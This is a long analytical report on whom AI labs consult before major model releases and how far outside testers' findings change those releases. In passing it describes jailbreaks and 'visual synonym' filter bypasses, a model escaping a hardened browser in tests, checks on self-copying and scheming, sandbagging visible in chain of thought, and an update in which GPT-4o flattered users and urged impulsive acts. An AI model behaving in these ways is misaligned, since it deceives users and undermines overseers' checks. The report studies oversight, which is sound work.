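# Who AI Labs Consult Before Releasing Major Models, and Whose Concerns Change the Outcome

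## How labs decide on a release and where outsiders can enter

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are companies that train large general-purpose AI models. When a lab finishes a major model, it decides whether to release it, when, to whom and with what safeguards. It can later restrict the model, withdraw it or bring it back. Before a release, labs commonly hire outside specialists to attack the model, give independent test organisations and government institutes access to it, and try it with business customers. Some also hear from professional advisers, and a few have put questions to the public.

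Consultation means asking people outside the lab for findings or views that could still affect the release decision. Its effect is hard to establish because labs decide in private and write their own accounts afterwards. A change counts as documented influence when a named source attributes it to an outsider's finding, advice, request or order.

Labs describe much of their release procedure in safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities require which safeguards before release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting its development. OpenAI is the easiest lab to follow from start to finish because it has published both its procedure and an account, with dates, of its 2026 release of Astra.

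| Stage | Where outsiders can enter | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Early access to unfinished versions; assessors working inside the lab | Almost anything, including the training itself |
| Capability tests | Specialist tests and expert opinion | Whether the lab treats the model as dangerous, and so which safeguards it needs |
| Safeguard tests | Attempts to break the safeguards | Refusals, filters, monitoring |
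| Internal review | Written opinions for the reviewers | Launch conditions, date, audience |
| Sign-off | Board members from outside management; governments | Go-ahead, delay or halt |
| Launch | Early users and customers | Who gets access next, and to which features |
| After launch | Flaw reports, regulators, the press | Fixes, restrictions, withdrawal |

### From checkpoint to launch

Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and the one outsiders test may differ from the one the public gets. Before GPT-4o's launch in 2024, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries spent several months testing checkpoints from different stages of training, according to OpenAI's account in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Early access gives the lab time to retrain the model, but test results may be out of date by launch day, whether or not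 they found a problem.

OpenAI has recently moved some scrutiny into this early stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that.

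The formal tests come next. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), every model the policy covers goes through automated tests before deployment. Staff test a variant that rarely refuses requests, so that the score reflects what an attacker could extract, and they treat the result as a lower bound. Each test has a preset score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a danger threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". Outsiders can enter at this stage, since a deep dive may include attacks by human experts, expert consultations, laboratory studies or work by independent evaluators.

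Astra shows this step in practice. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules, and said it would bring in government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. The decisive warning therefore came from OpenAI's own process, perhaps with help from experts it did not identify, and the wider outside testing was still only planned when the first delay began.

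By September 1 the evidence was firmer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Staff suspected that the model had seen some of the problems in training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during that test. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI then classed Astra as Critical.

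Once a model has crossed a threshold, the lab has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and what risk remains. The protections include training the model to refuse and safeguard classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Much of the evidence comes from red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. Red teamers mainly look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it is confident that Astra resists attack better because of its internal and external jailbreak testing.

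The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose different launch conditions. It commits to keeping its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours outsiders' concerns that a tighter filter could address over those that would require a delay. Competitors can also affect the terms of a release without being consulted, because OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer.

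The framework also determines which concerns can trigger a threshold. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement because it considers those risks plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and now handles it through usage rules. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law, does cover harmful manipulation but describes its approach there as exploratory. It sets the scale of severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. No threshold covers a teacher's worry about cheating or a translator's worry about work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the planning stage, before any testing, determines which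 impacts get emphasis and which stakeholders take part.

A lab can stage a release, opening access to a few users first and to the public later. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, then to a larger programme for defenders. The lab normally publishes a system card with the model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also discloses its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarise them.

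After launch, anyone with access to a model can criticize it. OpenAI lists user complaints, regulators and the press among the ways it may learn of an incident, and it decides at least every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. But reporting a flaw can be difficult. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems, run by labs, security bodies and incident databases, for *FLARE-AI* (2026). Only three accepted anonymous reports, and many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

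Labs may also come to need some outsiders less. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays anyone who can break its safeguards. In October, it marked the goal as completed in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. The comparison covers only one narrow kind of attack, but where the result holds, outsiders who bring only jailbreaks have less to offer than before.

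### Who holds the final decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company, oversees both. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that an agreement with California's attorney general allows the committee to halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no seat on the commercial company's board. Delaware's attorney general required that separation, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

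This is the nearest thing to an outsider's veto at the three labs, though people disagree about how near. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the restructuring, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result was a substantial improvement, because directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders in safety decisions. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, was more doubtful. She told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and that the public sees little of how either works. Committee members are in any case directors of OpenAI's parent with a duty to its mission, and the people a release affects did not choose them.

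Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, gave the release decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust, whose trustees hold no shares, as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. But the trust's main power is to appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. This gives it influence over the board that oversees the chief executive, but that influence is slow to take effect if a launch is days away.

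It is somewhat unclear who would have the final say on a dangerous model today. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate in Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus to defer to the board on such a question. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, read the filing as showing who can pause a release, and urged investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target.

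For release decisions, Google DeepMind names a governance function, while the other two labs name an officer. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels goes on general release only after the appropriate governance function, made up of Google employees, has found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

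Formal power is also a poor guide to what happens under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. Even so, directors who consider halting a valuable launch know that a board's decision can be reversed in this way.

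### Testing, advice, approval and compulsion

Outsiders can play four quite different parts in a release, and labs' announcements tend to run them together under words like "worked with".

- Testing answers the question of what the model can do, or whether its safeguards hold. A tester may never learn what the lab plans to do with the answer.
- Advice concerns whether the lab should release the model, and on what terms. The lab is free to ignore it.
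- Approval means that the release cannot go ahead without someone's consent.
- Compulsion means that someone with legal force behind them can order the lab to act, whatever the lab thinks.

OpenAI's two frameworks give outsiders only the first two parts, and make both optional. The company will work with independent evaluators if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinion as one part of the evidence. In the newer document, OpenAI again writes that it "may solicit" outside input. By contrast, general risk management standards treat consultation as part of every stage. Ziosi and colleagues follow those standards but leave consultation out of their survey of open problems to keep its scope manageable, so consultation has had less attention than testing.

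California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A lab must therefore carry out outside testing if its framework commits to it, but the law doesn't require this if the framework says only that the lab "may" do so. Direct government orders to stop or change a launch are a separate and much stronger tool.

Test results can influence a release more than advice does, even when the tester makes no recommendation. If a test puts a model over a threshold, the lab's own rules require stronger safeguards, but no rule requires the lab to act on an adviser's recommendation to wait. People whose concerns a test can measure therefore have an advantage.

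### Representativeness and performative consultation

Representativeness is how far the people consulted resemble, or answer to, the people a release will affect. Someone can easily do one without the other. An elected official, for example, answers to many people but is typical of few of them. The GPT-4o testers spoke 45 languages between them, so in that respect they resembled the model's users far more than a group of Californian engineers would. But OpenAI picked them, and no population could replace them or ask them to explain themselves.

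The standard tool for judging whether participation gives people any power is the eight-rung ladder from town planning that Sherry Arnstein published in "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. On the lowest two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people round or to treat their attitudes as the problem. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because people may hear and be heard but cannot make sure that anyone acts on what they say. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, people can bargain with the authorities or decide for themselves.

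Much of what labs do falls on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Publishing a system card is informing, surveys and invited comments are consultation in her narrower sense, and a hand-picked panel whose advice the company alone weighs is close to placation. The outside roles in OpenAI's two frameworks do not reach partnership.

The ladder fits AI releases imperfectly. Arnstein was writing about residents and their neighbourhoods, and it is unclear whether a biologist testing a model for weapons knowledge should have, or would want, "citizen control" over the launch. Arnstein also admitted that the eight rungs are a simplification and that a realistic ladder might need 150. An exercise on a low rung can still be useful, since a tester with no formal power may find a flaw so serious that no sensible company would release the model with it.

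Performative consultation is a narrower charge. It means that a lab asks for views that have no realistic chance of changing its decision. Whether the charge applies depends on timing as much as on power. If a lab invites comments the day before a fixed launch date, the consultation is performative about the date, though the lab may still be able to adjust a filter in response. An unchanged release does not prove the charge, because the outsiders may have found nothing worth changing. Better evidence would be that the launch date was already fixed or that the lab never replies to the comments it receives.

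### Grading outcomes and evidence, with GPT-2 as an example

Comparing a weapons expert with a customer or a citizens' panel takes a common measure, and two scales supply it. One grades what happened to the release:

1. no change
2. disclosure only, where the lab publishes the concern and goes ahead as planned
3. safeguard changed
4. timing or audience changed
5. release withheld or withdrawn

The other grades the evidence by whether it comes from the lab, the outsider, press reports, or agreement between them. Agreement is the strongest evidence because a lab gains from appearing to listen, an outsider gains from appearing to matter, and the contracts that give outsiders access can limit what they may say. A high outcome grade doesn't imply merit, since a small fix may be all a finding called for. Each grade applies to one finding about one release, because the same outsider may change one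 thing and fail to change another.

GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, shows how the scales work. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers set by training). It released the two middle versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, it gave access to the unreleased versions to researchers at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues described the results in OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

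The Cornell team asked people how credible they found the model's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. OpenAI wrote that the small gap between the top two made it more inclined to release the largest version. On the outcome scale, this is a weak case of a change in timing or audience, because OpenAI reported only a shift in inclination and didn't say when it would otherwise have released the model. On the evidence scale, it is the lab's own account. The Cornell researchers later published their experiments in a journal, with a co-author from OpenAI. The article confirms the findings but doesn't show how much they influenced OpenAI's decision.

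Middlebury researchers, by contrast, showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four different ideologies after further training on extremist writing. OpenAI published this finding and released the full model anyway, so the grade is disclosure only. The evidence is better here because Middlebury also published its own report. The reassuring finding thus got more credit for moving the decision than the alarming one did. That may have been a fair reading of the evidence, since OpenAI had also seen no strong signs of misuse by then. Still, the case shows that outside advice can speed up a launch.

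Even the weak grade for Cornell may be too generous. OpenAI had chosen to release the model in steps before the partners reported, and a staged plan tends towards full release unless something stops it. In August 2019 two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the largest version, so withholding the original protected much less than it had in February. Either fact could explain the November release without Cornell. Showing that advice caused a change requires some reason to think the lab would otherwise have acted differently, such as an earlier plan that it dropped or a decision-maker who names the advice as the reason. It is not enough that the advice came first or that the adviser was in touch with the lab at the time. The White House knew in advance that OpenAI would slow Astra in August 2026, but an official there told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed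 the administration of their plans" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On this evidence, the government was told about the delay but did not cause it.

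## Invited red teamers and subject experts

The first outsiders to test an unreleased model are often individuals the lab has picked, such as chemists, lawyers and security researchers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has invited such people to red-team its major models since DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. The company mostly asks them how a model misbehaves, and only occasionally asks whether to release it.

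### From invitation to fix

Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, explain that internal teams generally choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results, and then invite testers suited to those areas. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking (a model's attempts to gain resources or avoid control). For DALL-E 3, an image generator, they were misinformation and bias. Testers can add areas once they start, but if nobody at the lab has a particular concern, the lab may not invite anyone likely to raise it.

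For GPT-4, OpenAI approached people with a track record in the areas it had chosen. Later, OpenAI (2023) advertised for a standing Red Teaming Network covering 26 fields, from child safety to steganography (hiding messages). It looked for expertise, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest. It also prioritized geographic diversity and did not require technical skill. OpenAI chose members for each project, so work was not guaranteed, and some might contribute as little as five hours a year. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements, and some projects could stay confidential indefinitely.

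Murgia (2023), a Financial Times journalist, interviewed more than a dozen of GPT-4's testers for *OpenAI's red team*. Testers spent 10 to 40 hours each on the model, and most earned about $100 an hour, or $1,000 to $4,000 each. Even if all fifty had worked the full 40 hours, the total would have been about one person's working year. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access can also give testers a head start in research or business. That advantage, like the pay, is a reason to want another invitation.

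Testers' findings depend on which version of a model they get. They can see the underlying danger in a version without safeguards, and learn which attacks still work from one close to release. OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. The centre found that the model could not do so effectively, but it had tested only earlier versions and could not train them further. Its result therefore did not cover the released version, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* acknowledges had improved in ways relevant to the task.

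Testers usually report in a set format: the prompt, the model's answer, the type of problem, a severity rating and notes. OpenAI's staff then check whether each answer breaks an existing company policy. If no policy covers the example, they write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues accept that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and in that case the company decides.

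Labs add testers' useful prompts to their training data and automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI staff had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. They can rerun such a test on later models without calling the tester back. This format suits problems that a tester can show in a conversation with the model, but it gives a tester who thinks the launch is too early no obvious place to say so. GPT-4o's testers, for example, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, and OpenAI built protections to detect this.

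### Who gets asked

OpenAI began recruiting experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50. Their fields included fairness, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged that the group leaned towards people with advanced degrees or industry experience, and that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably affected how they probed the model's politics and values, and had favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already worry about. OpenAI had also designed and tested most of its safeguards in English, from a US-centric point of view. Murgia reported that Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester.

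The group that tested GPT-4o was about twice as large. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) also lists testers by name, so anyone who doubts OpenAI's account can at least look for them.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also used different kinds of red team. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six exercises from public reports. For its first Claude model, Anthropic hired crowdworkers and later published all 38,961 of their attacks. For Claude 2, it tested for national security risks and kept the findings private because it considered them too sensitive. DeepMind used language models to attack its Gopher model.

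The choice of participants skews what a red team finds. Crowdworkers and event audiences in these exercises had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to repeat whatever worked quickly, so harder attacks could go untested. Experts had more time and freedom, but their findings reflected the views of whoever had selected them. *STAR* (2024) tried to spread the effort more evenly. It gave 225 recruited red teamers generated instructions, each naming one rule to make the model break, and collected 8,360 conversations in a month. This design makes it harder for participants to concentrate on the easy areas, but it covers only risks for which the safety policy already has a rule.

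Red teaming as a wider field also draws on a narrow range of people. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners in eight countries, all with a computer science background and 15 of them PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part, so the sample partly reflects who had time to talk. But academics also produced or co-produced 73 of the 107 red-teaming datasets and code collections the researchers counted. If labs build automated tests from this material, computer scientists' idea of harm will shape the results even where no computer scientist is on the red team.

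Working conditions affect who stays. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. Their average age was 26, two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. It found that organisations resisted the work and marginalised vulnerable red teamers, and that subtle risks to vulnerable users were often discovered only after release. Many interviewees did red teaming as a regular job, so the findings apply only loosely to a professor who tests a model for 20 hours.

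The psychological strain is more general. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) traces it to repeatedly playing malicious characters and then documenting the harm, and treats mental health support as a matter of workplace safety. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), non-disclosure agreements have historically kept workers from speaking up about their conditions, and support is hard to provide consistently across organisations and borders. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that the work can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups, and recommend fair pay, informed consent and access to mental health care. This risk also makes it harder to recruit representative testers responsibly, since a lab that wants to know how its model treats a minority has to ask members of that minority to read the model's most harmful outputs.

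### DALL-E 2 and images of people

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL-E 2. OpenAI adopted one of their main suggestions, to limit the first release to trusted users, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). At first only about 400 people had access, including OpenAI staff, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists, and they could not use it commercially. The testers also found that "visual synonyms", harmless-sounding descriptions of things that look like forbidden ones, got past the block on sexual images. OpenAI strengthened the block before release.

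On the outcome scale, the limit on users is a change of audience, which is more than most red teams achieve. It is less certain how much the testers caused it, because OpenAI was probably already leaning towards limiting access. It had released GPT-2 in steps. It had then given GPT-3 to selected commercial customers while scholars were still probing it for bias, and in 2021 Sandhini Agarwal of its policy team told Vox that maybe this "should change for future models".

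No comparable evidence shows that the red team's advice mattered for images of people. DALL-E 2 produced stereotyped pictures of lawyers and flight attendants, and when OpenAI's researchers tried removing sexual images from the training data, the model generated fewer women overall. OpenAI asked early users not to share realistic images containing faces, and to flag any output that seemed wrong. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 update* linked the request to biases the company was still trying to understand, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* attributed the restriction to fear of fraud with fake pictures of celebrities and politicians. Neither explanation credits the red team with the restriction.

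OpenAI soon lifted its rule against sharing realistic faces. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* reported that the company emailed testers to say they could now share realistic faces of people who did not exist, because it had added two safeguards against deepfakes. The system now rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* credited early users with a different change, saying their reports of biased images had helped the company design and check a new technique. On this subject, the influence of people who got access after launch is better documented than that of the experts involved before it.

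### What GPT-4's testers changed

Murgia's interviews and OpenAI's system card make it possible to follow several findings from GPT-4's testing to an outcome.

| Who raised it | Finding | What OpenAI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew White, chemical engineer | Connected to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, GPT-4 suggested a possible chemical weapon and a place to make it | Changed the model to stop such answers before launch | Safeguard changed |
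| Lauren Kahn, military researcher, and other security testers | Unexpectedly detailed help with a cyberattack on military systems | Trained the model to refuse malicious cyber requests | Safeguard changed |
| Roya Pakzad, human rights researcher | Stereotypes about marginalised groups, even in later versions; more invented facts in Farsi than in English | Acknowledged remaining bias and weak testing in other languages | Disclosure only |
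| Boru Gollo, lawyer | Prejudiced answers about particular groups | Acknowledged remaining bias | Disclosure only |
| Forecasters chosen for their track record | Waiting another six months would reduce pressure on competitors to rush | Published the prediction | Disclosure only |

The evidence for the cybersecurity change is comparatively good, because the testers saw the answers become safer over the months and OpenAI separately described the training. But OpenAI was already teaching the model to refuse many kinds of request, and might have made the change without the testers.

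OpenAI may have done more about the chemists' concerns than the human rights researchers' because they were easier to address, not necessarily because it cared more about them. A refusal can block a request for a nerve agent, but it cannot easily remove a stereotype from an ordinary answer. OpenAI did act on some social harms. Maarten Sap, an expert on toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, told Murgia that the company had done well at removing overt toxicity, and that the model pushed back when he tried to get it to recommend conversion therapy. Still, the testers whose problems remained were also the ones working in Farsi or from Nairobi, as OpenAI's own admissions about language and region would suggest.

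The forecasters are the most revealing case because OpenAI asked them about the launch itself. OpenAI was worried that releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between labs and lower safety standards, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work first. It asked the forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect that risk, and they predicted that a further six-month delay and a quieter announcement would both reduce it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and described its forecasting methods as experimental. The forecasters had not recommended a delay, and six months is a long time for a company to wait. But OpenAI had asked these outside experts for evidence, the evidence favored a delay, and OpenAI did not report any delay in response.

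Many testers also worried about what would happen once the model could use outside tools. OpenAI launched plug-ins, which let ChatGPT do this, within weeks of GPT-4's release, and said it had tested them first. It is unclear whether the testers raised the worry during their work or only afterwards with a journalist, which weakens this as evidence that OpenAI ignored their advice.

### Expert probing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

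By 2025, OpenAI was using biologists differently. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, from expert probing, in which specialists judge what a model can do. The company used expert probing before releasing ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for the user, and again before releasing GPT-5.

The specialists worked with a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to answer any request, even if the answer could do harm. They wrote their own biological scenarios, each covering a process from start to finish, and tried to complete them with the model's help. Then they scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also marked where it gave usable help with a specific step and where it gave only a summary. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model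 could bring a motivated beginner materially closer to doing the work competently.

Letting experts write the scenarios has a clear advantage over a fixed test, since they know which steps people usually fail at. But the experts were guessing about novices. Someone with years of laboratory experience fills gaps in instructions without noticing, and may therefore overestimate what a beginner could do with them. An expert may also underestimate how much a beginner needs an explanation that the expert finds trivial. A trial with real novices would measure the effect more directly, but it is slower and raises safety problems.

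Probing could matter more than red teaming, because OpenAI's framework ties stronger safeguards to what a model can do. A high score from biologists could help decide whether a model needs a filter at all, while a successful jailbreak may lead to a better filter. OpenAI reports only that the scores formed part of the overall assessment for both launches and does not attribute a particular safeguard or delay to them, so their influence is plausible but undocumented. Qualified specialists may also become harder to find. Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is as models improve.

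### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, is unusually open about how the update came to be released. It is also one of the most detailed accounts of a lab weighing expert testers' unease against quantitative results, although these testers were OpenAI employees, not outsiders.

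The testers were experienced model designers who spent time talking to each new version, which staff called a "vibe check". Some said this version felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no test for it in the release process. The automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small share of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Managers had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. They launched it because users seemed to like it, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

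The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI believes this probably pushed the model towards agreeable answers. The A/B test then relied partly on the same buttons, so it partly measured whether the model won the approval it had been trained to win. The testers' vague discomfort was the only check that did not depend on user approval.

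By Sunday, April 27, feedback and early usage had shown the problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The testers' warning had changed nothing before launch, and the company withdrew the update because of what happened afterward.

The warning did change OpenAI's rules. The company promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when human judgement is the only evidence of them and A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Those volunteers would be outsiders, but they may enjoy flattery as much as the A/B group did. OpenAI otherwise reserves external red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, so a routine update can reach hundreds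 of millions of people before any invited outsider has seen it.

### Is red teaming security theater?

Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon, describe offering red teaming as a cure for every risk, and so quieting regulators, as "security theater", a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They do not call the practice itself useless. In all six exercises they examined, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

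Feffer and colleagues found that every red-teaming exercise they reviewed turned up problems, but none ended in a decision not to release the model. Developers often did not specify what they had fixed, and only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. The researchers also argue that a lab's own red team may never recommend stopping a launch because it has a conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it have no power to stop the launch.

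None of the six cases ended in a cancelled release, but that is limited evidence that testers lack influence. The cases came from public reports, and a lab that quietly shelved a model would have little reason to report it. Fixing the problem may also be the right response to a finding. Those exercises were not just for show, since DALL-E 2, which was not among the six, had a smaller launch after testers gave their advice, and GPT-4 underwent real changes after testers reported chemistry and cybersecurity findings.

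The criticism is stronger when applied to launch timing. GPT-4's forecasters had no visible effect on the launch date. The sycophancy case complicates the structural argument, because the people who sensed a problem were insiders, and they lacked authority just as outsiders do. Independence would not have helped them much. They needed a rule allowing OpenAI to delay a launch on a hunch, and the company wrote one only after their hunch had proved right.

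In OpenAI's reply, Ahmad and colleagues concede that red teaming is no panacea, citing Feffer's paper, and they thank Feffer for advice. They defend red teaming as one of several tools, most useful for new kinds of models that don't yet have reliable tests. They also write that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold labs accountable for the risks it uncovers.

Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for any red-teaming exercise, including how much risk is acceptable, who must carry out the fixes and who will see the report. The question about acceptable risk matters most for a release, because a lab that sets the limit only after seeing the results can always judge them acceptable. OpenAI has answered some of the questions for some models. Ahmad and colleagues describe several findings that led to a fix or a new test, but they don't say how many led to neither, so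 nobody outside OpenAI can work out how often invited testers' findings lead to a change.

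## Independent evaluation organisations

An independent evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that applies its own methods, whether or not the lab pays it. Invited experts, by contrast, usually test what the lab asks them to test and report in the lab's format. METR measures how well a model carries out long tasks by itself. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims and deceives the people overseeing it. SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone cause biological harm, and Irregular, a security company, tests hacking ability. These organisations can sometimes publish under their own names, so readers can compare the lab's account of a test with the evaluator's.

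### What evaluators receive and return

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that are meant for the public or ready for production. For GPT-5, in 2025, it also gave them early checkpoints and some of its own test results, which showed where the model had improved. The assessors used their own tests, such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and METR's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

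Organisations testing the model's biology and hacking abilities had access to it with and without its safeguards, which helped them tell whether a low score came from a lack of knowledge or from refusals.

Several evaluators could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This matters most for work like Apollo's, because an evaluator who sees only the answers can't tell a model that deliberately does badly on a test from a weak one. The reasoning may show that the model did badly on purpose.

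Evaluators first give the lab preliminary results. miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* traces the dates for GPT-5. METR got its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI launched the model on August 7. If those results had shown a serious problem, OpenAI would have had six days to fix it without moving the launch. The lab then summarises the work in its system card, and some evaluators publish a fuller report, as METR and Irregular did for GPT-5 and Apollo did for OpenAI's earlier o1 model.

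Evaluators also review a lab's written arguments. Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it thinks the danger from its models is acceptable, and METR has reviewed several. For one review of the February 2026 report, Anthropic gave METR five passages cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A reviewer with this material can catch weak reasoning, but depends on the company for most of the facts.

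Evaluators have to keep much of this secret even from their own colleagues. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Labs would be unlikely to share unreleased models without such precautions, but the secrecy also means that fewer people inside METR can question a result before it is sent out.

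### How long evaluators get

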